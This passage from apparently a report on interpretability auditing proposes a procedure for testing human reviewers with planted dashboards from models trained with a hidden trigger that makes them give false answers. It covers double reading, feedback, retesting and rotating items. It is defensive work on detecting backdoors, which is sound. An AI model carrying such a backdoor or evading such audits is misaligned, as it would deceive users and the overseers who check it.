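An organisation could go beyond the legal minimum by combining the methods above, as in the following proposed procedure, which nobody has tested as a whole. "Seeded" means that testers mix planted cases with ordinary work. In this example, reviewers look for features that respond to a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes a model give false answers.

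1. **Build the items.** Testers train some models with a known trigger and otherwise identical models without one. They make dashboards from both, and use edits and interventions to confirm which features respond to the trigger. Some planted features should have strong examples that suggest the wrong label.
2. **Check the items.** People who did not build the dashboards try to solve them with plenty of time. Testers remove any that lack the necessary evidence, that nearly everyone solves, or that look different from ordinary dashboards.
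3. **Give a qualifying test.** New reviewers read 60 dashboards, half of them planted. This measures whether they can recognise the problem when it is common.
4. **Add hidden items to daily work.** About 3% of the dashboards in each reviewer's queue are planted. Testers add harmless dashboards from the matching models as well, so that they can count false alarms.
5. **Record a first reading.** Before seeing a machine-written label or a colleague's opinion, the reviewer writes a label and a rival to it, gives the probability that the feature responds to a trigger, and predicts which of ten new texts will activate it. The reviewer may also answer that the dashboard doesn't show enough.
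6. **Get a second reading.** Another reviewer does the same without seeing the first answers. If they disagree, a third person edits the text or intervenes on the feature to find out who is right.
7. **Give feedback.** Once both readings are final, the reviewers see the new texts' actual activations and learn whether the item was planted. Testers then remove planted items from the audit's records. They hold back the answers to some items so that they can use them again.
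8. **Test again.** After six months, reviewers take another set of 60 new dashboards. Testers also slip a few of the held-back items into the queue to see whether each reviewer gives the same answers as before.

Step 6 doubles the reading time. Giving the second reader only the dashboards that the first one flagged would save time, but it would catch false alarms but no missed problems. If a team doesn't have time to read everything twice, it could give the second reader the flagged dashboards plus a random sample of unflagged ones, and use the sample to estimate how many problems the first readers are missing.

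Testers should report scores from the balanced sets separately from scores on hidden items, because people tend to flag less readily when problems are rare. Both scores are fairly imprecise for an individual. If a reviewer finds 80% of the 30 planted features in a set of 60, the 95% interval is about ±14 percentage points. A reviewer who reads 400 dashboards a month would see about 72 hidden items in six months, which narrows the interval to about ±9 points. A low score on one set is a good reason to offer more practice, but not to remove someone from the job.

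Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted items. Every few months, testers could show them a mix of planted and real dashboards and ask which ones they believe were planted. If they guess well, the testers need new items made by a different method. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its false threats every year. An interpretability team would probably have to replace a larger share, because a few reviewers who share an office could tell one another about a memorable dashboard.
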